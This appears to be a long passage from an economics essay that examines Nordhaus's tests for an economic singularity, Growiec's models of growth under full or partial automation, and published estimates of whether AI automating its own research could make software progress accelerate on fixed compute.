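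More fundamentally, the tests can only detect a change that has already begun. Under Growiec's theory, full automation would turn people and programs from complements into substitutes, so the elasticity itself would change. Data from an economy where people still have to do some essential tasks can't show how soon that might happen. The tests are good evidence that computers had not begun to accelerate growth by 2014, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century.

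### The tests in the age of AI

AI has changed some of the trends since 2014, most clearly in investment. According to Pilz and colleagues, the cost of the leading AI computing clusters doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, so the result of the fifth test is now much more strongly positive for this part of the capital stock.

This surge also shows that Nordhaus's extrapolation is fragile. Software rose from 0.7% of private assets in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012. At that growth rate, it would reach about 2.7% in 2026 and 80% only around 2116. But if AI computers made up 0.1% of a country's capital and their share doubled every year, they would account for more than half of all capital within nine years. Such growth could not last, but even a few years of it would make a century-long forecast unreliable.

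Pilz and colleagues' figures, however, imply that performance per dollar in the leading clusters rose about 25% a year, compared with about 70% in Nordhaus's long-run series. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't show capital goods getting cheaper at an increasing rate, as the third test requires.

Falling prices and rising spending suggest that demand for AI computing is elastic, in Quiggin's sense. But companies bought more chips partly because AI models had improved and partly because they expected future profits. Both would have raised spending even at constant prices, so these trends don't cleanly measure the elasticity.

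Evidence from firms that use AI points the other way. Demirer and colleagues found that, in software development, code and the human work that follows it are strong complements. By Nordhaus's reasoning, as code gets cheaper, it should make up a smaller share of the cost of finished software, and people's time a larger share. This evidence covers one industry at an early stage, but AI has spread unusually far there.

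The tests on productivity and income respond more slowly. Nordhaus defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, and the world economy still grows by about 3%. A one-percentage-point rise in one country's productivity growth would matter a great deal for living standards, but it would be weak evidence of a singularity. Nordhaus warns that productivity growth can speed up for many other reasons.

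Capital's share of income would be more informative. His projection implies a share of about 40% in 2015 and, if the trend continued, about 45% in 2026. A share near 45% would mean only that the slow rise had continued. A rise of several points within a few years, along with an increase in computing's share of investment, would be much harder to reconcile with his conclusion, though economists would still have to rule out housing and monopoly profits as the cause.

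### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growiec and colleagues think this productivity paradox is over and that computers now show up even in those statistics. Yet the trends they list for the digital era include a slowdown in the growth of total factor productivity, also called multifactor productivity.

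Their own results suggest that the paradox disappeared for a time and then returned. Digital software contributed especially strongly to American growth in the 1970s and again from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, after which its contribution declined. Nordhaus similarly finds that productivity growth rose after 1990 and that the rise lasted until the mid-2000s.

The usual explanation for digital technology's weak contribution to output is that adoption takes time. A firm that buys computers has to train its staff, rearrange its work and often replace other equipment before it gains much. Growiec and colleagues apply this explanation to the years since the mid-2000s. They suggest that the weak contribution of digital software may be an interlude before a wave of AI-driven automation, though they call the idea speculative.

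Solow made his remark only a few years before productivity growth picked up, which gives this reply some support. Growiec's theory also allows for a long delay. But a delay can explain any disappointing figure unless its proponents say how long it should last. Delay also explains the small effect of new AI tools better than it explains the fading gains from personal computers and the internet, which firms have had decades to adopt.

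Other bottlenecks would explain the same figures even if there were no delay. A commenter on Quiggin's post, whose company had sold image-processing programs to printers for 13 years, said processing speed had doubled about once a decade, not every two years, because disks and memory improved more slowly than processors. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates how a thousandfold gain in one component can produce a much smaller gain for the customer. Waiting longer would not help that customer unless the slower components improved too.

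### Free goods and missing output

The other reply is that output has grown faster than GDP shows. Statisticians value goods at their market price, so a free map or a free search adds nothing directly to GDP. They can also miss improvements in goods that people pay for. If a phone costs the same as last year's but does twice as much, measured real output will be too low unless the price index counts the improvement.

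Nordhaus accepts that official statistics miss some of the gains from information technology, but argues that this matters much less than technology companies claim. He first points out that American businesses bought 77% of the information technology sold in the country in 2002, while consumers bought 23%. If better programs help an airline fill more seats, statisticians capture the gain in the airline's productivity even if they misjudge the programs. GDP can therefore miss only the gains from technology that consumers buy, and those purchases equal about 2.5% of GDP.

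He then supposes that official figures understate the growth of these consumer goods by 10 points a year, which he considers an upper bound. His paper puts the effect on total productivity growth at 0.025 points a year, but this looks like an arithmetic error, because 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. The corrected effect is ten times as large and no longer negligible next to productivity growth of about 1% a year.

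A second calculation covers free services. Nordhaus assumes that 245 million American adults spend an hour and a half online each day, that a third of this is for personal use, and that each hour is worth $9 more than what they would otherwise be doing. He estimates the missing value at about $135 billion in 2015, or 0.7% of GDP. But half an hour of personal use a day at $9 an hour comes to about $400 billion a year, roughly 2% of GDP. If the missing value was zero in 1995, counting it would have added about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, instead of the 0.04 points in the paper.

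With both corrections, the missing growth comes to about 0.35 points a year. That would be a substantial error in the accounts, and Nordhaus dismisses it too quickly, but it would not turn a negative test into a positive one. The first and last tests require productivity and wages to grow at an *increasing* rate, and correcting a constant error would raise growth by the same amount every year. The error could hide an acceleration only if it kept getting larger.

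The error might not be larger than it was in the past. Nordhaus points out that the accounts also missed much of the value of indoor plumbing, anaesthetics, electric light and antibiotics. He cites the economist Robert Gordon's argument that the unmeasured benefits of those inventions are much larger than the benefits of information technology. If Gordon is right, better accounts would raise estimates of past growth by more than estimates of recent growth, and the slowdown since the middle of the twentieth century would look larger.

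## When would growth speed up, and when would it explode?

Growiec uses equations to work out how fast an economy would grow if machines did all the thinking, because data from an economy in which people still do much of it can't show this. Depending on the assumptions, his model predicts anything from growth that fades away to growth that becomes infinite. Full automation alone makes growth fast but steady. Growth explodes only if the machines also become more productive without limit.

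### Growiec's results, case by case

Only machines (K) and knowledge (A) can grow without limit in the model, so the long-run path depends on how quickly each of them grows. Machines follow a simple rule:

yearly change in K = sY − δK

Here s is the savings rate, the share of output that the economy invests in new machines. The depreciation rate, δ (delta), is the share of machines that wear out or become obsolete each year. Knowledge comes from research, which needs hardware and software just as production does:

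yearly change in A = A^φ × R(X, S)

R is a function with the same properties as F. Knowledge already helps research by making research software more productive, and the exponent φ (phi) measures any extra help from past discoveries. Past discoveries give no extra help when φ is zero, but each one makes the next easier when φ is above zero.

Research has been the main engine of growth so far. As Growiec argues in *What will drive global economic growth in the digital age?* (2023), if every essential task in production or in research were automated, building more programmable machines would become the main engine instead. Growiec's 2025 slides split this result into the cases below. "Research equipment" means the machines that researchers use, such as computers and laboratory instruments. The last column adds hardware-augmenting progress, which makes each machine more productive. Population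 is constant in all cases.

| Automation | Research equipment | Extra help from past discoveries | Growth if hardware doesn't improve | Growth if hardware improves without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in production, research or both | With or without | φ from 0 to 1 | Steady, from building machines | Explosive, from more and better machines |
| Partial or none | With | φ above 0 | Steady at the same rate, from building machines | Explosive, from machines and knowledge |
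| Partial or none | With | φ = 0 | Steady, from machines and knowledge | Steady, from knowledge |
| Partial or none | Without | φ = 1 | Steady, from knowledge | Explosive, from knowledge |
| Partial or none | Without | φ below 1 | Ever slower, from knowledge | Slowing, steady or explosive, depending on φ |

According to the first row, automating research is enough even if people still do some of the thinking in production. More machines then produce more knowledge, which makes human thought more productive at least as fast as machines accumulate, even though the number of people stays constant.

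This assumes that knowledge can improve every human task without limit. Research might make a bridge engineer thousands of times more productive, but it is hard to see how it could do the same for a judge who has to hear both sides of a case. If even one essential task is like the judge's, automating research won't remove the bottleneck.

### How much can one human step hold back?

In the two-step task described earlier, output could never exceed 4 as long as only people could do the second step. In a task with many equally important steps, the limit depends on the share of steps that only people can do, m. If the elasticity of substitution between steps is still 0.5 and machines do unlimited work on all the other steps, output can rise to 1/m². That is 4 if people have to do half the steps, 100 if they have to do a tenth, and 10,000 if they have to do a hundredth. Human thought is the bottleneck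 in all three cases, but in the last one the economy becomes enormous before it reaches the limit.

The limit also rises if the human share keeps shrinking. Maximum output grows by about 3% a year if m falls by 1.5% a year, and by 25% a year if m falls by about 10.6%. An economy could therefore grow very fast for decades while automation remained partial, as long as machines kept taking over more of the remaining steps.

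These figures are optimistic because they assume that everyone who loses work in one step can do the remaining steps equally well. If people can't move between steps at all, the limit is only 1/m. When people have to do a hundredth of the steps, that limit is 100 instead of 10,000.

Growiec and colleagues contrast their framework with earlier models of automation, including one that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019. In those models, machines can by default do only part of each task, whereas Growiec and colleagues assume that machines can in principle do all of it. In the example, the disagreement is about whether m ever reaches zero. Any positive m stops growth in the very long run unless people become more productive at the work that is left. Over a few decades, how fast m falls may matter more than whether it ever reaches zero.

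### Growth under partial automation

In the second row of the table, partial automation surprisingly leads to the same long-run growth rate as full automation, provided that research uses equipment and gets extra help from past discoveries. This is again because knowledge multiplies human thought. More machines speed up research, knowledge then grows faster than the stock of machines, and eventually thought is plentiful and machines are scarce. On these assumptions, full automation might still make growth accelerate sooner.

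*Industry 4.0?* reaches a different result because Growiec revised the research equation. In the version above, past discoveries raise the output of the whole research sector, including its machines, which Growiec realized is a form of hardware-augmenting progress. In the revised version, past discoveries improve only the software side of research. Partial automation then gives steady growth at best, not clearly faster than in the industrial era. Growth is always slower than under full automation with the same savings and depreciation, because software never becomes abundant enough for each machine to produce as much as it could.

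The claim that growth can't speed up until machines can do everything therefore depends both on there being steps that only people can do and on how past discoveries help researchers. Growiec's revised equation fits his other assumptions better than the original does, but his reason for it is theoretical. We would need evidence from actual research to show which equation is closer to the truth.

The revised model also allows for discoveries that become harder to make as knowledge accumulates. If they do and automation remains partial, growth keeps slowing but never stops. In one such case, knowledge grows with the square of time, so its growth rate is 4% in year 50, 2% in year 100 and 1% in year 200. If society also loses a fixed share of its knowledge each year, growth eventually stops.

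Growiec gives the fall of Rome as an example of lost knowledge, but he thinks the rate of loss has been very low since printed books became common. He also thinks search engines and digital libraries have made research easier on balance, even if ideas are getting harder to find in fields close to a physical limit.

Lasting stagnation is less of an outlier than Growiec and colleagues suggest when they describe its conditions as highly restrictive. It requires only that some essential tasks always need people and that new ideas become harder to find, and neither assumption is unusual among economists.

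### The growth rate under full automation

Under full automation, software eventually becomes so abundant that output depends only on the number of machines. Output is then aK, where a is the most that one unit of machines can produce in a year. Putting this into the rule for machines and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sa − δ

Growth equals the savings rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. Technical progress doesn't appear in the formula, because better instructions add almost nothing once there are too few machines to carry them out. The economy grows by using part of its output to build more machines, which produce more output.

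We can apply the same arithmetic to today's economy, although it isn't fully automated. If its capital is worth three years of output, each unit of capital produces a third of a unit of output a year. If the economy also saves 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital each year, capital grows by 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or about 3.3% a year, which is close to actual growth.

For growth of 25% a year with the same savings and depreciation, a has to be 1.2, meaning each year's output would have to be worth 1.2 times the entire capital stock, including every building, road and power station. That is 3.6 times the output per unit of capital in the example of today's economy.

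Higher savings would make the target easier to reach, and faster depreciation would make it harder. In their US data, Growiec and colleagues use annual depreciation rates from 2.6% for buildings to 31.5% for computers. The table shows how much output each unit of capital must produce for 25% growth.

| Savings rate | Output per unit of capital needed, 5% depreciation | Output per unit of capital needed, 31.5% depreciation |
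|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.63 |

An economy that saved 90% of its output could grow by 25% a year with machines no more productive than today's. No country saves that much, and people would have to go without most of what the machines produced. But if a few owners of machines received nearly all the income, they might not be able to spend much of it, and savings could rise well above 25% of output. Growiec treats the savings rate as a constant, so his model can't show whether this would happen.

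The 31.5% rate for computers probably exaggerates the problem. Much of the loss in value occurs because newer computers are better, and that part would shrink if computers stopped improving.

### How much could each machine produce?

Growth of 25% requires output per unit of capital to rise 3.6-fold. In Growiec's framework, that rise has to come from software that makes better use of each machine. How much software can raise output per unit of capital depends on the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software, for which the earlier calculations used 0.6 and 0.83.

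At an elasticity of 0.6, even unlimited software raises output by a factor of only 3.4. If machines are the only hardware, each unit of capital would then produce about 1.14 units a year, and the economy would grow by just under 24% a year. This is within the 20% to 30% that Growiec and colleagues forecast.

At an elasticity of 0.83, unlimited software raises output 61-fold. Each unit of capital would produce about 20 units a year, and the growth rate would be around 500%. Growiec and colleagues chose this elasticity for their American data, so their calibration implies long-run growth about twenty times as fast as they forecast.

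The economy would take a long time to get there, because software would first have to become far more abundant than hardware. Once machines supply nearly all of both, adding computers no longer raises the ratio of software to hardware. The ratio then rises only with knowledge, the skill of programs and the share of machines that are programmable, and the last two have upper limits. At the higher elasticity, software would have to become about 13 times as abundant relative to hardware before growth reached 25%.

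The forecast of 20% to 30% therefore comes from the past growth of compute, not from the production function. Growiec and colleagues assume that output would eventually grow as fast as compute has. Testing the forecast against the production function would require measuring how much a fully automated economy could produce with each unit of capital, and no such economy exists.

### Would compute keep growing at its past rate?

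In the model, the stock of machines grows only when the economy invests part of its output in machines. Compute has also grown because budgets have risen and prices have fallen. For example, better chips accounted for about half of the growth in performance among the leading AI clusters that Pilz and colleagues studied.

Compute budgets can grow faster than the economy only while compute is a small part of it. Once compute makes up most of the capital stock, its budget can grow only as fast as output, and output grows only as fast as compute. At that point the past growth of budgets adds nothing more, and growth depends on the formula.

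Falling prices raise a more awkward question. Growiec and colleagues count a faster chip as more capital, but the rule for machines assumes that one unit of output always buys the same amount of capital. If chips become cheaper, a unit of output buys more and more. Calling this amount q changes the growth rate to:

g = sqa − δ

The growth rate then rises for as long as q does. Today's economy, for example, grows by 3.3% a year. If q rose by 10% a year for all its machines, the growth rate would reach 25% a year after 13 or 14 years and about 85% after 25 years.

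The past growth of compute is a poor guide if chips stop getting better. If they keep getting better, economic growth will pass through 20% to 30% and keep rising. It would hold steady in that range only if output per unit of capital, savings and depreciation happened to combine to produce such a rate, for reasons unrelated to past compute growth.

The example with q also overstates growth, because it assumes that every machine gets cheaper at the same pace. Chips have become cheaper very quickly, but warehouses and cranes have not, and an economy needs all of them. The more slowly the other machines get cheaper, the closer growth stays to the rate in the original formula.

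### What makes growth explosive?

Explosive growth follows from a small change to the equation for steady growth:

dY/dt = kY^(1+ε)

The left side is how fast output rises, k is a constant, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, kY^ε. Growth is steady if ε is zero and explosive if it is positive.

When output grows at a rate g, the growth rate itself rises at a rate of εg, so 1/g falls by ε each year. Growth and output become infinite when 1/g reaches zero, which takes 1/(ε × initial growth rate) years. If growth starts at 3% and ε is 1, 1/g starts at about 33 and reaches zero after about 33 years.

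| ε | Years to infinite output, starting at 3% growth | Years to infinite output, starting at 25% growth | Increase in output needed for the growth rate to rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 4 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 67 | 8 | 100-fold |
| 0.1 | 333 | 40 | 10 billion-fold |
| 0.01 | 3,333 | 400 | 10^100-fold |

The last column matters most in practice. With an ε of 0.1, growth is explosive in the mathematical sense, but the economy has to become ten billion times larger before its growth rate rises from 3% to 30%. It would almost certainly reach some physical limit before then, and for centuries nobody could tell its growth from steady growth. With an ε of 1, the economy needs to grow only tenfold. The size of ε therefore decides whether a model's prediction of explosive growth has any practical meaning.

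Some writers define the term by speed instead. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth of world output explosive if it exceeds 30% a year. A fully automated economy that grew by 35% every year would meet his definition, although its growth rate would never rise and its output would never become infinite.

The summary of his report by Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker, describes a loop in which more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. Growiec's fully automated economy has the same loop but grows steadily. Whether growth is steady or explosive depends on how much output rises when the economy doubles everything it can accumulate. If output also doubles, the economy grows by the same percentage in each round of the loop. If output more than doubles, the percentage rises with each round, and growth is explosive.

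### Better machines and the explosive loop

Hardware-augmenting progress can make output more than double when the number of machines doubles. Suppose that each time output doubles, experience and research make every machine about 7% more productive. Some of the extra output pays for more machines. Ignoring depreciation, this economy follows the explosive equation with an ε of 0.1. If each doubling of output made machines 41% more productive, ε would be 0.5.

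Under full automation, better software also raises the output of each machine, but only up to the maximum, a. A warehouse with ten robots can move more parcels if a better program plans their routes. Eventually, though, no program can make those ten robots move more. Stronger or faster robots could exceed that limit.

Under partial automation, hardware-augmenting progress can cause an explosion even though people remain essential, as the second row of the results table shows. Machines are never scarce for long, so the number of new discoveries depends on human thought and existing knowledge. Knowledge makes human thought more productive, and past discoveries also make research easier. Together, these effects make knowledge follow the explosive equation with φ in place of ε. Full automation is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for explosive growth in Growiec's model.

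Growiec excludes all the explosive cases because thermodynamics prevents machines from becoming more efficient forever. This limit rules out infinite output but not a very large increase in growth.

The reason is that machine productivity determines the rate of growth in a fully automated economy. In an ordinary growth model, a one-time improvement in machines makes the economy richer but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. In a fully automated economy, the same improvement raises the growth rate permanently. The economy that saves 25%, loses 5% and grows by 25% a year would grow by 55% a year if its machines became twice as productive. If they became ten times as productive, output would double about every three months. After an 85-fold improvement, it would double every ten days.

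Growiec's hardware revolution works in the same way. Growiec and colleagues add a new kind of machine, M, to the hardware in their equation:

X = ζN + K + ωM

Each unit of M is ω (omega) times as productive as an existing machine. If a unit of M costs the same to build as a unit of K, the long-run growth rate becomes sωa − δ. An ω of 85 would be enough for a technological singularity in the paper's sense, with output doubling steadily every few days.

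At the pace of the past 60 years, computing becomes 85 times as energy-efficient in less than ten years. But robots, factories and power supplies would have to improve as much, because growth depends on all the machines that the economy needs. Growth in the coming decades depends much more on how far thermodynamics allows each kind of machine to improve than on the fact that a limit exists.

### Would AGI bring the singularity?

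In his 2022 book, Growiec expected that AGI would almost certainly bring the singularity, whereas in the Brookings paper of August 2024 the singularity also requires a hardware revolution. In another chapter of the book, *Bracing for Artificial General Intelligence* (Growiec, 2022), he writes that a new AGI might go through an intelligence explosion, in which one improvement in its cognitive abilities leads to another. In a journal article published a month before the Brookings paper, Growiec (2024) discusses how economic forecasts could account for the "upcoming singularity".

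The difference between the book and the Brookings paper is partly a matter of wording. A rise in growth from 3% to 25% a year would be unprecedented, and many people would call it a singularity. But Growiec and colleagues list accelerated growth and singularity as separate scenarios, so by their own definitions the 2022 and 2024 claims conflict. Growiec's 2025 slides also mix the singularity with AGI. A slide about when AGI might arrive lists estimates for the singularity, at around 2050, next to AGI forecasts.

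An intelligence explosion doesn't remove the conflict. In the 2024 model, a more intelligent AI can improve programs and add to knowledge, but both raise output only up to the maximum that existing machines can produce. Even a perfect AI would leave long-run growth at sa − δ if it had to work with the same kinds of machine.

The two claims are compatible if AGI would soon invent the new machines, because a shortage of compute would make them very profitable. Growiec and colleagues mention in a footnote that further technological revolutions are "actually quite likely", given how fast computing power and AI are improving. On this reading, AGI leads to the singularity through a hardware revolution, and the 2022 book left out the intermediate step.

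But the extra step makes the conclusion less certain. If AGI had an 80% chance of producing the hardware revolution, the singularity would be likely but far from certain. Growiec and colleagues say the chance depends on how far AI can improve itself and how difficult the hardware breakthrough is, both of which are unknown. They add that AI would have to run on the new machines. If some essential programs couldn't be adapted to them, the old computers would remain the bottleneck and growth would not accelerate again.

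New machines without AGI wouldn't be enough either. *Industry 4.0?* considers quantum and biological computers that might multiply the world's compute, and concludes that on their own they would do no more for long-run growth than a new source of energy, because people would still have to do the tasks that programs can't. According to the article, adaptive general-purpose AI seems to be the only way to full automation, and more specialised inventions such as self-driving cars and cooking robots wouldn't achieve it.

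The later position is easier to defend. The 2022 claim depends on AGI finding a breakthrough of unknown difficulty, and Growiec's equations describe only what would happen after that breakthrough.

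## Could software alone produce a singularity on existing computers?

In Growiec's model, better software can't keep speeding up economic growth once machines are scarce. But AI might still improve explosively on a fixed stock of computers, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If AI became good enough at AI research, each better program would do more research and produce still better programs. Published estimates of the ratio that determines whether this could happen fall on both sides of the threshold. A rough calculation from 2026 suggests that AI doesn't yet contribute enough to its own improvement to keep progress accelerating.

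### Computers waiting for a program

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) presents an early version of the idea. It examines a forecast by several AI researchers that computers would cheaply exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades, before 2060. Critics usually dispute the software prediction, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program human-level AI.

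Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarizes their reply. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Perhaps progress depended on rare insights that extra people couldn't hurry. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten. Shulman and Sandberg then reasoned as follows:

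1. The more hardware an AI runs on, the more it can do, because it can run faster, be larger or exist in more copies.
2. If hardware is the obstacle, someone will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford to run it. It will take up nearly all of its developer's computers, so further progress will have to wait for more hardware.
3. If software is the obstacle, computers will go on improving while researchers search for the missing insight. When they find it, they will have far more hardware than one human-level AI needs. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang".
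4. An early singularity should therefore be gradual, and a late one abrupt.

Salamon (2011) similarly argued that if software is the obstacle, the first human-level AI may be able to run much faster than a human mind as soon as it exists.

AI has since developed more as the second step describes. Developers have spent more on compute every year, so there should be little overhang. But the second step leaves out the difference between training an AI and running it. Training a modern AI takes far more compute than running one copy, so the same chips can run a great many copies once training ends.

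Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate divides the number of tokens (fragments of text) OpenAI could generate in a day, about 10 trillion, by the number that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research skills, about 500,000.

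This calculation assumes that an AI with expert research skills would cost no more to run than current models. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to free all those chips. Still, training an AI on all of a developer's chips could leave a large overhang afterwards. But the change could be less abrupt than Shulman and Sandberg feared, because AI is taking over research in stages.

### When does each improvement speed up the next?

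The modern argument asks what happens if compute stays fixed and AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much work a program does with a given amount of compute. E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to that effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

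While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, a program that needs half as much compute can run in twice as many copies, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(dA/dt)/A = kA^(λ−β)

Here k is a constant. The equation is the one for explosive growth from the previous section, with λ − β in place of ε. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

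Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.7. Each doubling of efficiency then requires about 1.6 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes only 81% as long. If β is 1.3, each doubling requires about 2.5 times as much research as the one before and takes 23% longer.

Better software can also make AI researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues assume that this raises research effort as much as adding researchers would, but call the assumption potentially questionable. A brilliant researcher may make discoveries that mediocre ones would miss, however many of them there were.

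### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio, r, follows from two growth rates. If software efficiency improves at a steady percentage rate, the growth of research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the efficiency of AI on a fixed task rises about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07.

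Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied several fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The research organisation Forethought published two reports in 2025. The first, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives only a range for r, from 1 to 4. The second, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates software progress with compute held constant and assumes that better software has driven half of recent AI progress.

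The table's last two columns show what each central estimate would mean if λ were 1, AI did all the research, and efficiency doubled every 4.5 months at first, as Chan and colleagues assume.

| Estimate | Field | r | Range | Gain in efficiency before progress is ten times as fast | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never happens | – |
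| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 2 quadrillion-fold | 7.6 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1 million-fold | 3.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 70,000-fold | 2.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 130-fold | 1.2 |

Only one of the five ranges lies entirely above one. The central estimates also have very different implications. At a central estimate of 1.07, a tenfold speedup would require an efficiency gain that is hard to imagine on any computer.

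Chan and colleagues estimate a faster acceleration than the middle rows of the table show. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and calculate that after about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast and software about 370 times as efficient. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that extra researchers add less and less. With the same ratio of λ to β but a λ of 1, the same tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years, and software would have to become about 3,900 times as efficient. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the difference between λ and β, which is even less certain.

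By the same arithmetic, software would become infinitely good less than two months after progress reaches ten times its present pace. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below one because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

### How good is the data behind these estimates?

Both growth rates in the ratio are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers in a field. A narrow count misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, and a broad one includes people whose work didn't.

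The efficiency rate is more uncertain. Recent estimates for AI run from 57% a year to tenfold a year or more. Dividing those two rates by Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff gives r values of 0.5 and 2.7, so the choice of estimate can decide the answer. Tadepalli finds that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove only 24%.

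Most of these efficiency rates also measure how quickly the compute needed to train a model is falling. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one, which may fall at a different pace.

The estimates could also be too high because software improved in years when compute was growing fast, and Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the improvement helps only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute is fixed at 100 units, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In this case, software progress would look rapid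 in past data but would stop soon after compute stopped growing.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support. He argues that ideas get harder to find, any slow step can hold up the rest of the process, and physical limits eventually apply. He adds that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. He thinks such an extraordinary hypothesis needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given.

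The returns-to-research condition partly answers this objection, because β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. That alone doesn't prevent an explosion. In the example with a β of 0.7, each doubling was harder than the last but still took less time. Thorstad would therefore need to show that difficulty rises faster than the AI workforce grows, and the estimates don't establish that either.

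His point about the burden of proof still holds. The equation is a poor guide to conditions that nobody has observed, and economists have tested it mainly on technologies that improve by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill themselves say that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and they call for experiments. The estimates are also not very independent, because Whitfill and Davidson each contributed to several of the papers discussed here, and these papers often draw on the same data.

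### Does AI research need more compute?

The condition on r leaves out the compute that AI researchers need for experiments. To find out whether a new training method works, someone has to train a model with it. If compute is fixed, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* expresses this objection with the same kind of formula that Growiec uses for hardware and software, and its example uses the same elasticity of substitution, 0.83. With that elasticity, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If the elasticity were 0.6 and labour and compute had equal weight, the speed-up would be less than threefold.

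A 30-fold speedup would at first fit a year of progress into 12 days, but that pace wouldn't last. Suppose the speedup is immediate, β is 1 and efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months. Software would become 30 times as efficient in about six months instead of 22. By then, ideas would be so much harder to find that efficiency would be growing no faster than it does now, and its growth would keep slowing. Society would still have to absorb almost two years of progress in six months.

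If compute and researchers are substitutes, there is no such limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They collected data from 2014 to 2024 on wages, staff, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and estimated how much more compute per employee a company uses when wages rise relative to the price of compute.

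The two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers contradict each other. Measuring compute as an amount of calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Measuring it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model used, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

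The two versions differ because they use different prices to interpret the same shift in spending. Over the decade, AI companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The first version uses the price of a calculation, which fell sharply relative to wages, so companies appear to have switched to the cheaper input. The second uses the price of a full-size experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so fast. Companies then appear to have spent more on an input that was becoming expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

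The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, with the other 90% going to experiments. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong, especially the second, which in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

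The first result isn't secure either. In a check that calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity fell to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as similar, but in their theory an elasticity below one rules out an explosion unless ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set off the explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

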